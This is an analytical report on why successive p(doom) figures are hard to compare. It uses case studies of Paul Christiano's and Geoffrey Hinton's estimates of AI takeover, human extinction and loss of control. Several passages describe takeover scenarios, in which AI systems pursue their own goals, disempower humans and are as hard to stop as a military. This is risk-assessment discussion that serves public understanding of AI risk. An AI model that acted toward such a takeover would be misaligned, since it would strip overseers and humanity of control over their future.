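# How changing definitions make one person's successive p(doom) figures hard to compare

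## What a p(doom) figure leaves unsaid

p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence leads to catastrophe. Researchers, executives and commentators give it as a percentage, usually in answer to an interviewer, and many of them have given it several times over the years. The term has no agreed definition. Some speakers mean the death of every human being. Others include futures in which humans survive but lose control of their fate, or any very bad outcome in which AI played a part. Speakers also differ over how soon the catastrophe has to come, and over whether the number assumes that anyone builds the advanced AI in question.

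### From forum joke to public question

According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term p(doom) started as an inside joke among "rationalists" at the end of the 2000s. The rationalists are a community centered on the web forum LessWrong, whose members habitually put probabilities on their beliefs. The earliest documented use is from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler wondered in a LessWrong comment why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). Tyler's examples of doom-sayers were Al Gore and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*, and the comment was not about AI in particular.

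For more than a decade the expression stayed within that circle. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of AI's dangers. That December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) called it a "morbid question making rounds in tech". It reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

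A change in one person's p(doom) may reflect a change in the question as well as in their view of the danger. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a figure above 80% in 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier. Comparing one person's figures looks safer than comparing two people's, since temperament and expertise stay roughly the same. But interviewers word the question differently, and a speaker who has spent two years thinking about AI may have come to mean something else by "doom".

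Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, contrasts p(doom) figures with the work of psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that expert forecasters were often too vague to be held to account. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. He is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the likelihood of specified disasters. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Whether or not these estimates are accurate, they specify an outcome and a date, so readers can tell what they refer to, which is not true of most p(doom) figures.

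The post *In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the term, despite its looseness, as a quick way to find out where someone stands, since an answer below 1% calls for a different conversation from an answer of 80%. That seems right for comparing strangers' views, because no ordinary difference in definition would explain so large a gap. Changes in one person's figure over time are harder to interpret. Those that attract comment are often a doubling or a halving, which a change of definition can easily produce.

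### Five things a figure has to fix

A p(doom) figure refers to a definite event, and to a definite sort of judgment about it, only when the speaker has settled five matters:

- the outcome, such as extinction or loss of control;
- the horizon, meaning the period within which the outcome must happen to count;
- the condition, meaning anything the figure takes for granted, such as that someone builds the technology or that governments agree no pause;
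- the causes counted, which may be misaligned AI alone (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or may include human misuse of AI and war;
- the kind of estimate, which may be the speaker's own reasoning or a view adjusted for what other people think.

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several things the term can mean. It can mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also mean the chance that we die shortly after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual work) or superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field), if that kind of AI arrives. King adds that it can mean "like 10 other things". King also says that the podcaster Lex Fridman uses the term for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future,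 and that many people extend it to nuclear war and climate change.

These readings depend on different beliefs. A person's figure for the next ten years may depend on whether they think large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can become AGI. Their figure for the risk if superintelligence is built depends instead on how hard they think it is to give such a system acceptable goals. Someone who became convinced that AGI was close would have good reason to raise the first figure but perhaps no reason to change the second.

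A forecast's time horizon can also change when someone else reports it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) accurately quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade", but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", which shortens the horizon from ten years to about four. A reader who compared the restated figure with a later one from Hubinger would be starting from a claim Hubinger never made.

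*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for decades that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky wants "action-conditional doom", a probability that depends on what people do about the danger. The post recommends at least separating the probability of doom if we build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall probability of doom. One reader objects that superintelligence will not come from present techniques, so the conditional figure may greatly overstate the danger, and that people will keep mistaking it for a forecast of what will happen. The objection is reasonable, but it supports labeling the number rather than leaving out the condition.

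People pay too little attention to which causes a p(doom) figure counts. Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all that runs from bad actors using AI as a weapon to systems slipping beyond human control. Someone who thinks mainly of loss of control in one interview and remembers engineered pandemics in a later one will give a higher number without having become more worried about anything. The number can rise further if the definition isn't limited to AI. The forecasters Harford cites put the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, compared with under 5% for AI.

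As for the kind of estimate, King mentions in passing the gap between a person's "inside view" and their "ultimate" probability. The clearer terms are independent impression, for what someone believes from their own reasoning before giving weight to other people's opinions, and all-things-considered estimate, for what they believe afterwards. Imagine a researcher whose own arguments point to 50% and whose respected colleagues mostly say 5%. The researcher might settle on 15%, and could honestly report either 50% or 15%. (The phrase "all-things-considered" also circulates in a looser sense, for a probability with no condition attached. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* uses it that way.)

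Nathan Barnard points out in *Taboo P(doom)* that p(doom) can mean either the probability that a bad outcome will happen or the probability that it is already inevitable. Barnard thinks people usually mean the former, and only that reading leaves room for anyone to prevent the outcome.

### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Of the five, the outcome causes the most trouble, since even the careful definitions have soft edges.

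Extinction, the death of all humans, is a narrower event than the death of most humans. *Disambiguating Doom* drew this distinction on LessWrong in 2010, a year after Tyler's comment. It used "gigadeath" for the death of billions and noted that humanity might recover from it. It also described an eternal dystopia, in which humanity need not go extinct but nearly everything worth having is gone.

In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but lose control over their future for good. The usual scenario is an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world. A takeover may or may not kill people, so a figure for takeover and a figure for extinction give the probabilities of different events.

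The broadest standard term is existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) sets out the two best-known definitions. Under Nick Bostrom's, from 2013, intelligent life that began on Earth either dies out too early or survives but suffers the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in desirable ways. Toby Ord's, from 2020, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves regards the two as essentially equivalent, because Ord's definition includes extinction, which destroys potential, and he intends the loss to be permanent.

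There is no fixed point at which a loss becomes drastic. Greaves uses a definition that refers to losing "a large fraction" of the future's value, and suggests that the fraction might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. A speaker who expects humanity to lose two thirds of what it could have achieved because of AI is therefore predicting an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold but not under the 90% one.

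"Potential" is even harder to define. Greaves prefers to measure the loss in expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Greaves's test case is a global dictatorship that is very likely to last until humanity dies out but has around a 1% chance of falling. If a free future is worth 100 and life under the dictatorship close to nothing, a takeover that replaces an assured free future cuts the expected value from 100 to about 1, so it counts as a catastrophe. If potential instead means the value of the best future that remains possible, the takeover has not reduced it and no catastrophe has occurred, which seems absurd.

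In 2050, it will be clear whether a forecast of extinction by that year has come true. A forecast of permanent disempowerment by 2050 is harder to settle, because people living under a regime that had disempowered them couldn't be certain it was permanent. They might still be arguing about it in 2100.

Suppose AI systems take over the reachable universe, which holds billions of galaxies, and leave humans the solar system, where everyone lives well. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on one's moral view and on whose potential counts. Barnard describes an outcome of this type, in which humanity fails to capture 99.99% of the future's value and yet everyone who is born has a very good life. The 99.99% figure comes from total utilitarianism, the view that the goodness of the world is the sum of all the welfare in it, so that happy people who never come to exist are an enormous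 loss. On many other moral views, little has gone wrong. Bostrom's wording refers to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which arguably includes AI systems, so if they did something admirable with the galaxies, that potential would survive.

By the same reasoning, extinction can occur without an existential catastrophe. Greaves argues that replacing *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe, impartially considered, if the successors are as intelligent and sentient as we are. One reader of *Taboo P(doom)* imagines conscious machines that outlive us all and spread a rich culture through space, and judges this "maybe not so bad". Most people who quote a p(doom) would surely still count the death of every human as doom. From here on, this report follows the usual convention that extinction always counts as an existential catastrophe.

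A reader of King's post gives an example of how different definitions can cause misunderstanding. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob gives 5%, meaning extinction, and concludes that building AI is worth the risk. Both think disempowerment very likely and neither is especially worried that AI will kill everyone, yet Alice believes that Bob thinks disempowerment improbable. The meaning of "x-risk", short for existential risk, also varies. Shendruk equates it with extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, narrows it to extinction by AI, but he says so at the outset, so the reader knows what his number will refer to.

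### How the readings constrain one another

If a person's beliefs are consistent, their figures for different readings of p(doom) limit one another. An outcome cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so the figure for extinction cannot exceed the figure for existential catastrophe, given the same horizon, condition and causes. Likewise, including more causes can raise a figure but cannot lower it.

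A longer horizon cannot lower the figure if the starting date and the condition stay the same. A forecast for "within ten years" covers 2023 to 2033 if made in 2023 and 2026 to 2036 if made in 2026, and neither period contains the other. A later date in the condition can lower the figure. A person who thinks hurried development is especially dangerous could consistently say 40% for a takeover if AGI arrives by 2036 and 30% if it arrives by 2050.

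For the condition that somebody builds AGI, the link is a standard identity of probability theory, in which the upright bar reads "given":

P(doom) = P(doom | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(doom | no AGI) × P(no AGI)

The left-hand side is the unconditional probability, which also includes cases where AGI never arrives. If doom requires AGI, the second product is zero, and the unconditional figure is the conditional one multiplied by the chance of AGI. If the speaker also counts, for example, a pandemic that someone designs with a weaker system, the second product is positive and adds to that figure.

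*In partial defence of p(doom)* contains an example of an unconditional figure. Its author's p(doom) is about 80%, and the other 20% comes mostly from the chance that the US government stops everyone from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Suppose that this chance accounts for 15 of the 20 points. The author's p(doom) if the government does not step in would then be 0.80 divided by 0.85, or about 94%. The author could therefore answer 80% or 94% without a change of view, depending on whether the question assumes that the government does not step in.

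No such rule connects an independent impression with an all-things-considered estimate. Other people's opinions can pull a figure up or down.

### One set of beliefs, four figures

A person whose beliefs never change might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 40% chance of arriving by 2036. They might also put the chance of an AI takeover at 30% if AGI arrives, whenever that is, and the chance of extinction at 50% if a takeover happens. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that the harm follows quickly and that AI causes neither outcome by any other route.

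| What the person takes "doom" to mean | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, if someone builds AGI | 0.30 | 30% |
| AI takeover by 2050 | 0.80 × 0.30 | 24% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 12% |
| Extinction by 2036 | 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 6% |

All four answers accurately report the same beliefs, yet the largest is five times the smallest. If the person says 6% to one interviewer and 30% to another three years later, headline writers will report growing alarm, or that a worried expert has calmed down if the interviews come in the opposite order.

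A person's figure can also stay the same when their view has changed. Suppose they say 12% one year, meaning extinction by 2050. A new result then leads them to lower their estimate of the chance of takeover given AGI from 30% to 15%. The next interviewer asks about takeover by 2050 instead of extinction, and they again answer 12% (0.80 × 0.15).

Anyone who has the inputs can redo these calculations and see which belief changed, but few speakers provide them. Paul Christiano, formerly the head of alignment at OpenAI, came close in April 2023 when he published separate figures for takeover, extinction and a broader irreversible failure.

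## Paul Christiano's several figures in the spring of 2023

In 2023 Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests. In late April he gave two figures in a single answer on Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency. Within days he published eight more, ranging from 7% to 46%. The eight are consistent with one another because he was estimating the probability of a different outcome with each one.

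### Two figures in one answer

The hosts, David Hoffman and Ryan Sean Adams, had interviewed Yudkowsky a couple of months earlier. According to Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023), they asked Christiano how likely a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was. He said there was something like a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead.

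Christiano said that Yudkowsky expects the world to change extremely fast once advanced AI exists. Christiano himself imagined something more like a year's transition, in which AI that is "a pretty big deal" leads to accelerating change and then further acceleration. He said many things in such a period may feel like AI problems because they happen so soon after people build AI. Overall, he thought this might bring the chance of doom up to 50/50 "shortly after you have AI systems that are human level".

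So the second figure covers more causes than the first, and probably more outcomes, though Christiano did not say on the podcast what "doom" included. The listing for the episode, Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, labels the segment "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI", which fits the first figure much better than the second.

Hoffman broadened the meaning of the first figure almost at once. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman told subscribers that Christiano saw a 10–20% chance of misalignment leading to "a catastrophic outcome for the human race". Unlike Christiano's wording, this also covers a takeover that leaves most people alive.

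### How the eight figures fit together

Christiano had seen people misinterpret the podcast numbers, so he posted a fuller list on LessWrong. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces it alongside readers' diagrams of how the figures overlap. There are three totals:

- **AI takeover, 22%.** In 15 of these points, AI systems that humans build take over. In the other 7, those systems do not take over but build even smarter AI, and a takeover follows at some later time.
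- **Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI, 20%.** "Powerful" here means capable enough to make human labor obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, account for 9.
- **Humanity's future irreversibly "messed up" within ten years of powerful AI, 46%.** This combines the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for mass death from other causes, and 15 for other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or "driving ourselves crazy".

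The totals overlap, so adding them would count some futures two or three times. Splitting the 46% into four separate outcomes shows which totals include each part.

| Outcome | Takeover | Most humans dead | Future messed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover that kills most humans within ten years | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Any other takeover | 11 | – | 11 |
| Most humans dead within ten years from other causes | – | 9 | 9 |
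| Some other irreversible mistake | – | – | 15 |
| **Total** | **22** | **20** | **46** |

The chance of a takeover or mass death is therefore 31% (11 + 11 + 9), although the separate totals for takeover and mass death add up to 42%. The chance that humanity gets through the decade after powerful AI without irreversible damage is 54%.

Dividing 11 by 22 gives 50%, but this is only a minimum for the chance that a takeover would kill most humans. As one reader of the post pointed out, the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no such limit. If there were a further 3% chance of a takeover that killed most people after the ten years were up, the answer would be 14 divided by 22, or 64%. Dividing 20 by 46 is safer, because both figures have the same ten-year limit and the second includes every case counted in the first. The result is that most humans die within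 those ten years in about 43% of the futures that go irreversibly wrong.

None of the eight figures is a probability of extinction. Asked what "most humans" meant, Christiano said more than half. He also admitted that the third total was somewhat imprecise, because he had labeled the 9 points "extinction" on the assumption that the probabilities of extinction and of most humans dying were close. By his numbers, the chance of extinction within ten years of powerful AI is at most 20% and could be much lower.

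The podcast's 50/50 corresponds closely to the 46%. The 10–20% is harder to match to a single figure. Its wording suggests the 11% for takeover with most humans dead, but the 15% for takeover by human-built AI also falls within the range, and the full 22% is just outside it.

A reader whose own figure was 80–90% had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, and was surprised that they disagreed less than that. The same reader asked for a short name for the 46%, since Christiano would not describe most of it as risk "from AI". That is correct, but only just, because 24 of the 46 points involve no takeover. One suggestion in the replies was "x-risk driven by explosive (technological) growth". Christiano's p(doom) is 22% if the term covers only harm that AI systems inflict by pursuing their own goals, and 46% if it covers everything that might go wrong in the upheaval.

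### What the figures assume about prevention

Another reader asked whether the numbers accounted for efforts to prevent disaster. Christiano replied that they did, calling them "all-things-considered estimates". He was using the phrase loosely and was not saying how much weight he gave to other people's opinions.

A third reader put the chance of catastrophe at 95% or more if governance of AI proved ineffective. Christiano answered that with no policy effort at all he might give takeover a 50% chance, compared with his 22%. He then corrected himself, saying the 50% should be compared with his 15%, because both were for takeover by AI that humans build. If nobody ever made any effort, he thought an eventual takeover was quite likely, perhaps 80–90%. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, because regulation is difficult to separate from the ordinary care a company takes with its products.

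The reader then explained that the 95% assumed that whatever people tried turned out to be insufficient. This makes a high number much easier to reach, since insufficient efforts, almost by definition, fail to prevent the catastrophe. Christiano's 50%, by contrast, includes the possibility that the problem is mild enough to need no special effort. Christiano still thought the gap reflected a real disagreement, because he had yet to hear a convincing argument that takeover is a very strong default. He was probably right, but the difference between 95% and 50% does not measure how large the disagreement was.

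Two of the three totals cover the ten years after powerful AI arrives, whenever that is, and the post includes no probability that it arrives by a particular date. Readers therefore cannot work out a figure for, say, mass death by 2040 from the post alone.

### Different numbers on different days

Christiano also warned that he gives different numbers on different days. Sometimes this is because he has considered new evidence, but usually it is because the numbers express his beliefs imprecisely. For the same question he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He told readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, which is too imprecise to distinguish 20% from 30%. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

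The small differences between the podcast and the post, from 50% to 46% and from "10–20%" to 22%, are therefore not evidence that Christiano changed his mind. One reader suggested that he report his average over many days, or the range his answers usually fall in, since a single day's answer is like one random draw.

### Headlines after the clarification

The best-known press coverage came on May 3, several days after the post. Business Insider put the 50% in its headline. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, a Fortune article, used the lower figure and kept the outcome it referred to, a takeover with many or most humans dead. Both articles quote both numbers, but Bove puts the 50/50 first and leaves out the explanation that connects it to the 10–20%, so the two quotations seem to contradict each other.

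Other publications then repeated the higher figure. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, relying on Business Insider, reported a roughly 50% chance of "the doom of humankind". Most readers would take that to mean that everyone dies, but Christiano's post gives that outcome at most a 20% chance in the decade after powerful AI. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, included Christiano in a table of well-known people's p(doom) values. Its note on his entry puts cumulative risks at 50% "when you get to human-level AI", which at least keeps the link to that milestone. PauseAI also warns on the page that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon.

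### Statements before and since

Christiano's earlier writing had given some people the impression that he was not very worried. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled that the first version of his 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like" led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent takeover was relatively unlikely. Christiano could still have thought a gradual loss of control was likely, so we can infer little about his total p(doom) from that impression.

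A similar impression appeared in the coverage in September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually "and be made safe", who now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control. The description of his views on gradual progress matches what he said on Bankless, but the claim that he expected AI to be made safe is hard to reconcile with the 22% probability he had given for AI takeover three years earlier.

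Christiano (2026) gave new estimates in a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, putting the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Axios quoted his expectation that "we will permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, but left out the percentages. He made further statements in November, in a series of lectures in Toronto and then in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

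| Statement in 2026 | Horizon | Condition | Closest figure from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% for loss of control (September) | One year | None stated | 22% for takeover, with no date |
| 15% for loss of control (September) | Three years | None stated | 22% for takeover, with no date |
| "Something like a coin flip" for takeover (lectures) | Three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% for takeover, with no effort to avoid it |
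| "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of takeover (interview) | One year | None stated | 22% for takeover, with no date |

The 15% equals Christiano's 2023 figure for takeover by human-built AI, but it is a far more alarming claim. In a fall 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, he gave a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Multiplying that 15% by his 22% for takeover gives about a 3% chance of takeover by 2030. This estimate is rough, because the interview may refer to a more capable system than the post does, and an early arrival might be more dangerous than a late one. Still, the rise from about 3% to 15% for nearly the same period is large, and a change of definition does not explain it.

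Much of that change must concern timing. Someone who still put the overall chance of takeover at 22%, but now expected the critical period within a few years, could consistently give 15% for the next three years. The September figures alone therefore do not show that Christiano had come to think powerful AI more dangerous once it exists.

The lectures are better evidence that he had become more worried. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened them by calling the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". He said that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He described the risk as a coin flip if development continued as rapidly as possible. In 2023 he had reached the same 50% only by assuming an unlimited period and no effort at prevention.

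He also told the audience that for most of them the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, compared this with the leading causes of death in the United States, the top two being heart disease and cancer. Each of those accounts for roughly a fifth of deaths, so taken literally the remark implies a probability of about 20% or more. That is well above the 11% Christiano had given in 2023 for most humans dying because of a takeover, though "AI accident" may cover more than takeover, and he made the remark in a lecture rather than as a considered estimate.

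Some coverage again changed the question. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, opened with coin-toss odds of a "world-ending AI takeover over the next year or so". That shortened the horizon from three years to about one and, at least in the opening line, dropped the condition that development goes as fast as possible.

In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked for the risk of a takeover within the next 6 to 12 months, and Christiano answered that it was more like 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported this rough answer as a single number. Compared with September's 4%, that number looks like more than a doubling in ten weeks. But 4% is itself closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio, since 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. Christiano may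 well have become more worried in the meantime. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. But his answer to Patel is too coarse to show how far his estimate had risen.

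## Geoffrey Hinton's own view and the view adjusted for others

Christiano gave each outcome its own figure, but since 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has given the same range, 10–20%, for several outcomes and periods. In June 2024 he said that his own reasoning pointed to a much higher number.

| Date and occasion | Outcome | Horizon | Hinton's answer |
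|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | AI "wiping out humanity" | None stated | "Not inconceivable" |
| June 2024, METR | "The existential threat" | None stated | Above 50%, or 10–20% allowing for others' views |
| December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | AI wiping out humanity | 30 years | 10–20% |
| April 2025, CBS | AI taking over | None stated | 10–20% |
| July 2025, stage interview | "Something catastrophic", then the death of everyone | 20 years | About 20% |
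| September 2026, BBC *Newsnight* | AI killing all humans | 10 years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| October 2026, the Guardian | AI wiping out humanity | Coming decades | 10–20% |
| November 2026, Channel 4 | AI exterminating mankind | None stated | "A significant chance" |

### Before the METR answer

In the CBS interview, Brook Silva-Braga asked whether they could put a number on the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity". Hinton joked that it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", then said it was not inconceivable and that he would say no more. News articles repeated the phrase, often without the question. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a post that transcribes the exchange, shows that he had just said Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons right away if he had them. He went on to worry about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible".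 The post's author took him to be more concerned about misuse than about well-meaning developers losing control, and could not tell whether he put the chance of extinction above 1%. The phrase therefore can't be used as a low starting point for a series of his p(doom) figures.

Later accounts give two conflicting figures for 2023. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says Hinton first spoke that year of a roughly 10% chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity. A 2026 newsletter says he put the chance of AI "taking over" at about 50%. Neither account says where he gave the figure.

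His tone in private settings was darker than either "not inconceivable" or 10%. *Are We Doomed?* (Galchen, 2024) describes a lecture he gave by video to University of Chicago students in January 2024. He was cheerful and "apparently certain that everything was going to go terribly wrong, and soon". Hinton, who was 76, told the class he had timed his life perfectly and would "die before the end". This is a reporter's impression of gallows humor, but it fits what he said five months later.

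### Two estimates in one answer

In a June 2024 question session at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, Hinton said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He thought a plausible figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know" was 10 to 20%. He held both views at the same time, the first as his independent impression and the second as his all-things-considered estimate.

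Adjusting for other people's opinions cuts Hinton's odds by a factor of at least four, since a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, while 20% is 1 to 4 and 10% is 1 to 9. Suppose that his own figure is exactly 50%, that the people he knows average 5%, and that he takes a weighted average of the two. He then reaches 20% by giving his own view a third of the weight, and 10% by giving it a ninth. Both weights are far more than he would get as one equal vote among a hundred colleagues, but they still leave most of the weight with other people.

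There are two different reasons to publish the lower number, accuracy and persuasion. On accuracy, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, puts the probability of doom below 0.01%. If Hinton can't explain why such a well-informed colleague is wrong, he has some reason to move his own estimate toward LeCun's. On persuasion, an audience may dismiss a scientist who thinks disaster is more likely than not, whereas 10% is harder to dismiss and still alarming enough to justify action.

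Hinton's wording fits both. "I don't say that" concerns what he tells people, which may differ from what he believes. If he was being modest, 10–20% is his real belief once he has taken everything into account. If he was being tactful, he still believed the risk was above 50% and offered the public a milder number. His reference to everyone's opinions makes modesty somewhat more likely, but the answer doesn't settle it. (At least one blogger made a similar downward adjustment and later abandoned it.)

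It is also unclear which outcome the above-50% figure refers to. Hinton was speaking of "the existential threat", which need not mean extinction. In a talk after he left Google, reported by MIT Sloan, he said that if we allow AI to take over "it will be bad for all of us", and that everyone is in the same boat "with respect to the existential threat". The threat there seems to be AI taking over. If he meant the same at METR, the figure covers takeover, and his figure for extinction could be much lower. He also said at METR that "we certainly have a good chance of surviving it", which is hard to square with thinking extinction more likely than not. A report that Hinton put the probability of extinction above 50% therefore goes beyond what he said.

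### What a reader loses with only one of them

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" and correctly describes it as a personal estimate. It leaves out his 10–20% figure, so readers don't learn that he chose not to use the higher number in public. The Conversation introduced a panel of five experts by citing his 10–20% as the chance of human extinction within three decades, but didn't mention that his own reasoning had led him to a much higher figure.

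Leaving out the independent impression can also distort an average of experts' figures. If three researchers' own reasoning gives 50%, 5% and 5%, the average is 20%. If the first researcher instead reports 15% after adjusting for the other two, the average falls to about 8%, because their opinions count both in their own answers and in the first researcher's.

An adjusted figure is also a poor guide to whether someone has changed their mind. In the earlier illustration, Hinton reaches 15% by giving his own view two ninths of the weight. If his own view then rose from 50% to 70% and his colleagues stayed at 5%, the adjusted figure would rise only to about 19%, and he could still say "10 to 20%". If his colleagues became more worried, the adjusted figure would rise even if his own reasoning hadn't changed.

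### The supposed fall from 50%

*What Are the Odds?*, the newsletter that gives Hinton's 2023 figure as 50%, says that he had "recalibrated" to 10–20% eighteen months later. It calls the shift telling and suggests he thinks the field is responding to the warnings. But the closest documented match for the 50% figure is the METR answer of June 2024, and in that same answer Hinton also gave the 10–20% range that the newsletter presents as a later revision.

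The 50% may also come from a forecast about timing. McAleese (2024), in *Geoffrey Hinton on the Past, Present, and Future of AI*, mentions a 50% probability while explaining that Hinton no longer thinks superintelligence is decades away. People could easily misremember a 50% chance that a technology arrives by some date as a 50% chance that it takes over.

Even if Hinton did say 50% for takeover in 2023, the newsletter would be comparing that with a figure it describes as "AI-caused catastrophe", and possibly comparing his own view with one adjusted for others' views. Its explanation is also hard to reconcile with his later remarks. In July 2025 he said that things were probably getting worse, because regulation was coming too slowly, and that people were doing very little about the existential threat.

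### The supposed rise from 10%

By contrast, after the BBC radio interview in December 2024, Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more* (2024) reported that Hinton had "upped" his prediction from 10% to as much as 20%. When the interviewer asked whether he had changed his analysis and his one-in-ten estimate, Hinton began his answer with "Not really" and then gave a range of 10% to 20%. Sajid Javid, the program's guest editor, remarked that Hinton's estimate was going up, and Hinton replied, "If anything."

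Hinton denied a real change and then allowed that, if there was one, it was upward. A headline saying his estimate doubled compares the old figure of 10% with only the top of the new range, though the bottom is also 10%. He had already given 10–20% at METR in June, so any move from a flat 10% to a range happened at least six months before the broadcast.

The outcome also changes within the Macao News article, where the figure first applies to AI wiping out humanity and later to a chance that humanity "will face catastrophe", which is broader. In the column on 凤凰网, the outcome changes over a longer period. The column gives 10% for catastrophic consequences in 2023, says Hinton raised the number a year later, and puts 10–20% for extinction in its headline. Because extinction is the narrower outcome, a rise from the first figure to the last would understate the change in his belief. But his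 "Not really" makes it doubtful that he was distinguishing between the two outcomes.

### Taking over and wiping out

By April 2025 the same range referred to a different event. Fortune reported on a second CBS interview, in which Hinton gave a 10–20% chance that AI would take over, called it a wild guess, and gave no date. PPC Land nevertheless reported a warning of a superintelligence takeover "within next two decades". The 4 to 19 years in its article are Hinton's estimate of when superintelligence might arrive, not of when AI might take over.

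Giving 10–20% for both takeover and extinction is consistent only if one thinks that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, or that AI is quite likely to cause extinction in some other way, such as through an engineered virus. Christiano, by comparison, put about half of his takeover probability on outcomes in which most humans were still alive ten years after powerful AI arrived. Hinton may hold one of these bleaker views, but it seems more likely that he uses one rough number for "AI goes terribly wrong" and lets the interviewer choose the words.

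Within a few lines of the July 2025 stage interview, the outcome given a 20% chance narrowed from any catastrophe to the death of everyone. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the journalist Nicholas Thompson suggests that Hinton's public comments amount to roughly a 20% risk of "something catastrophic" within two decades. Hinton answers "More or less, yes", and adds that such numbers are all gut feelings. He has been comparing AI to a tiger cub, so Thompson asks whether the same odds and period apply to the tiger eating its owner, and Hinton calls that a good bet. Moments later they settle on a 20% chance that it "devours all of us". Thompson supplied the 20%, the 20 years and the first definition, but the summary above the transcript describes the result simply as Hinton's estimate.

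### The statements of 2026

In September 2026 Victoria Derbyshire of *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the claim, then in the news, that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) includes that quotation, but also reports that he told the BBC the probability was "over" 10%, a word that came from Derbyshire's question.

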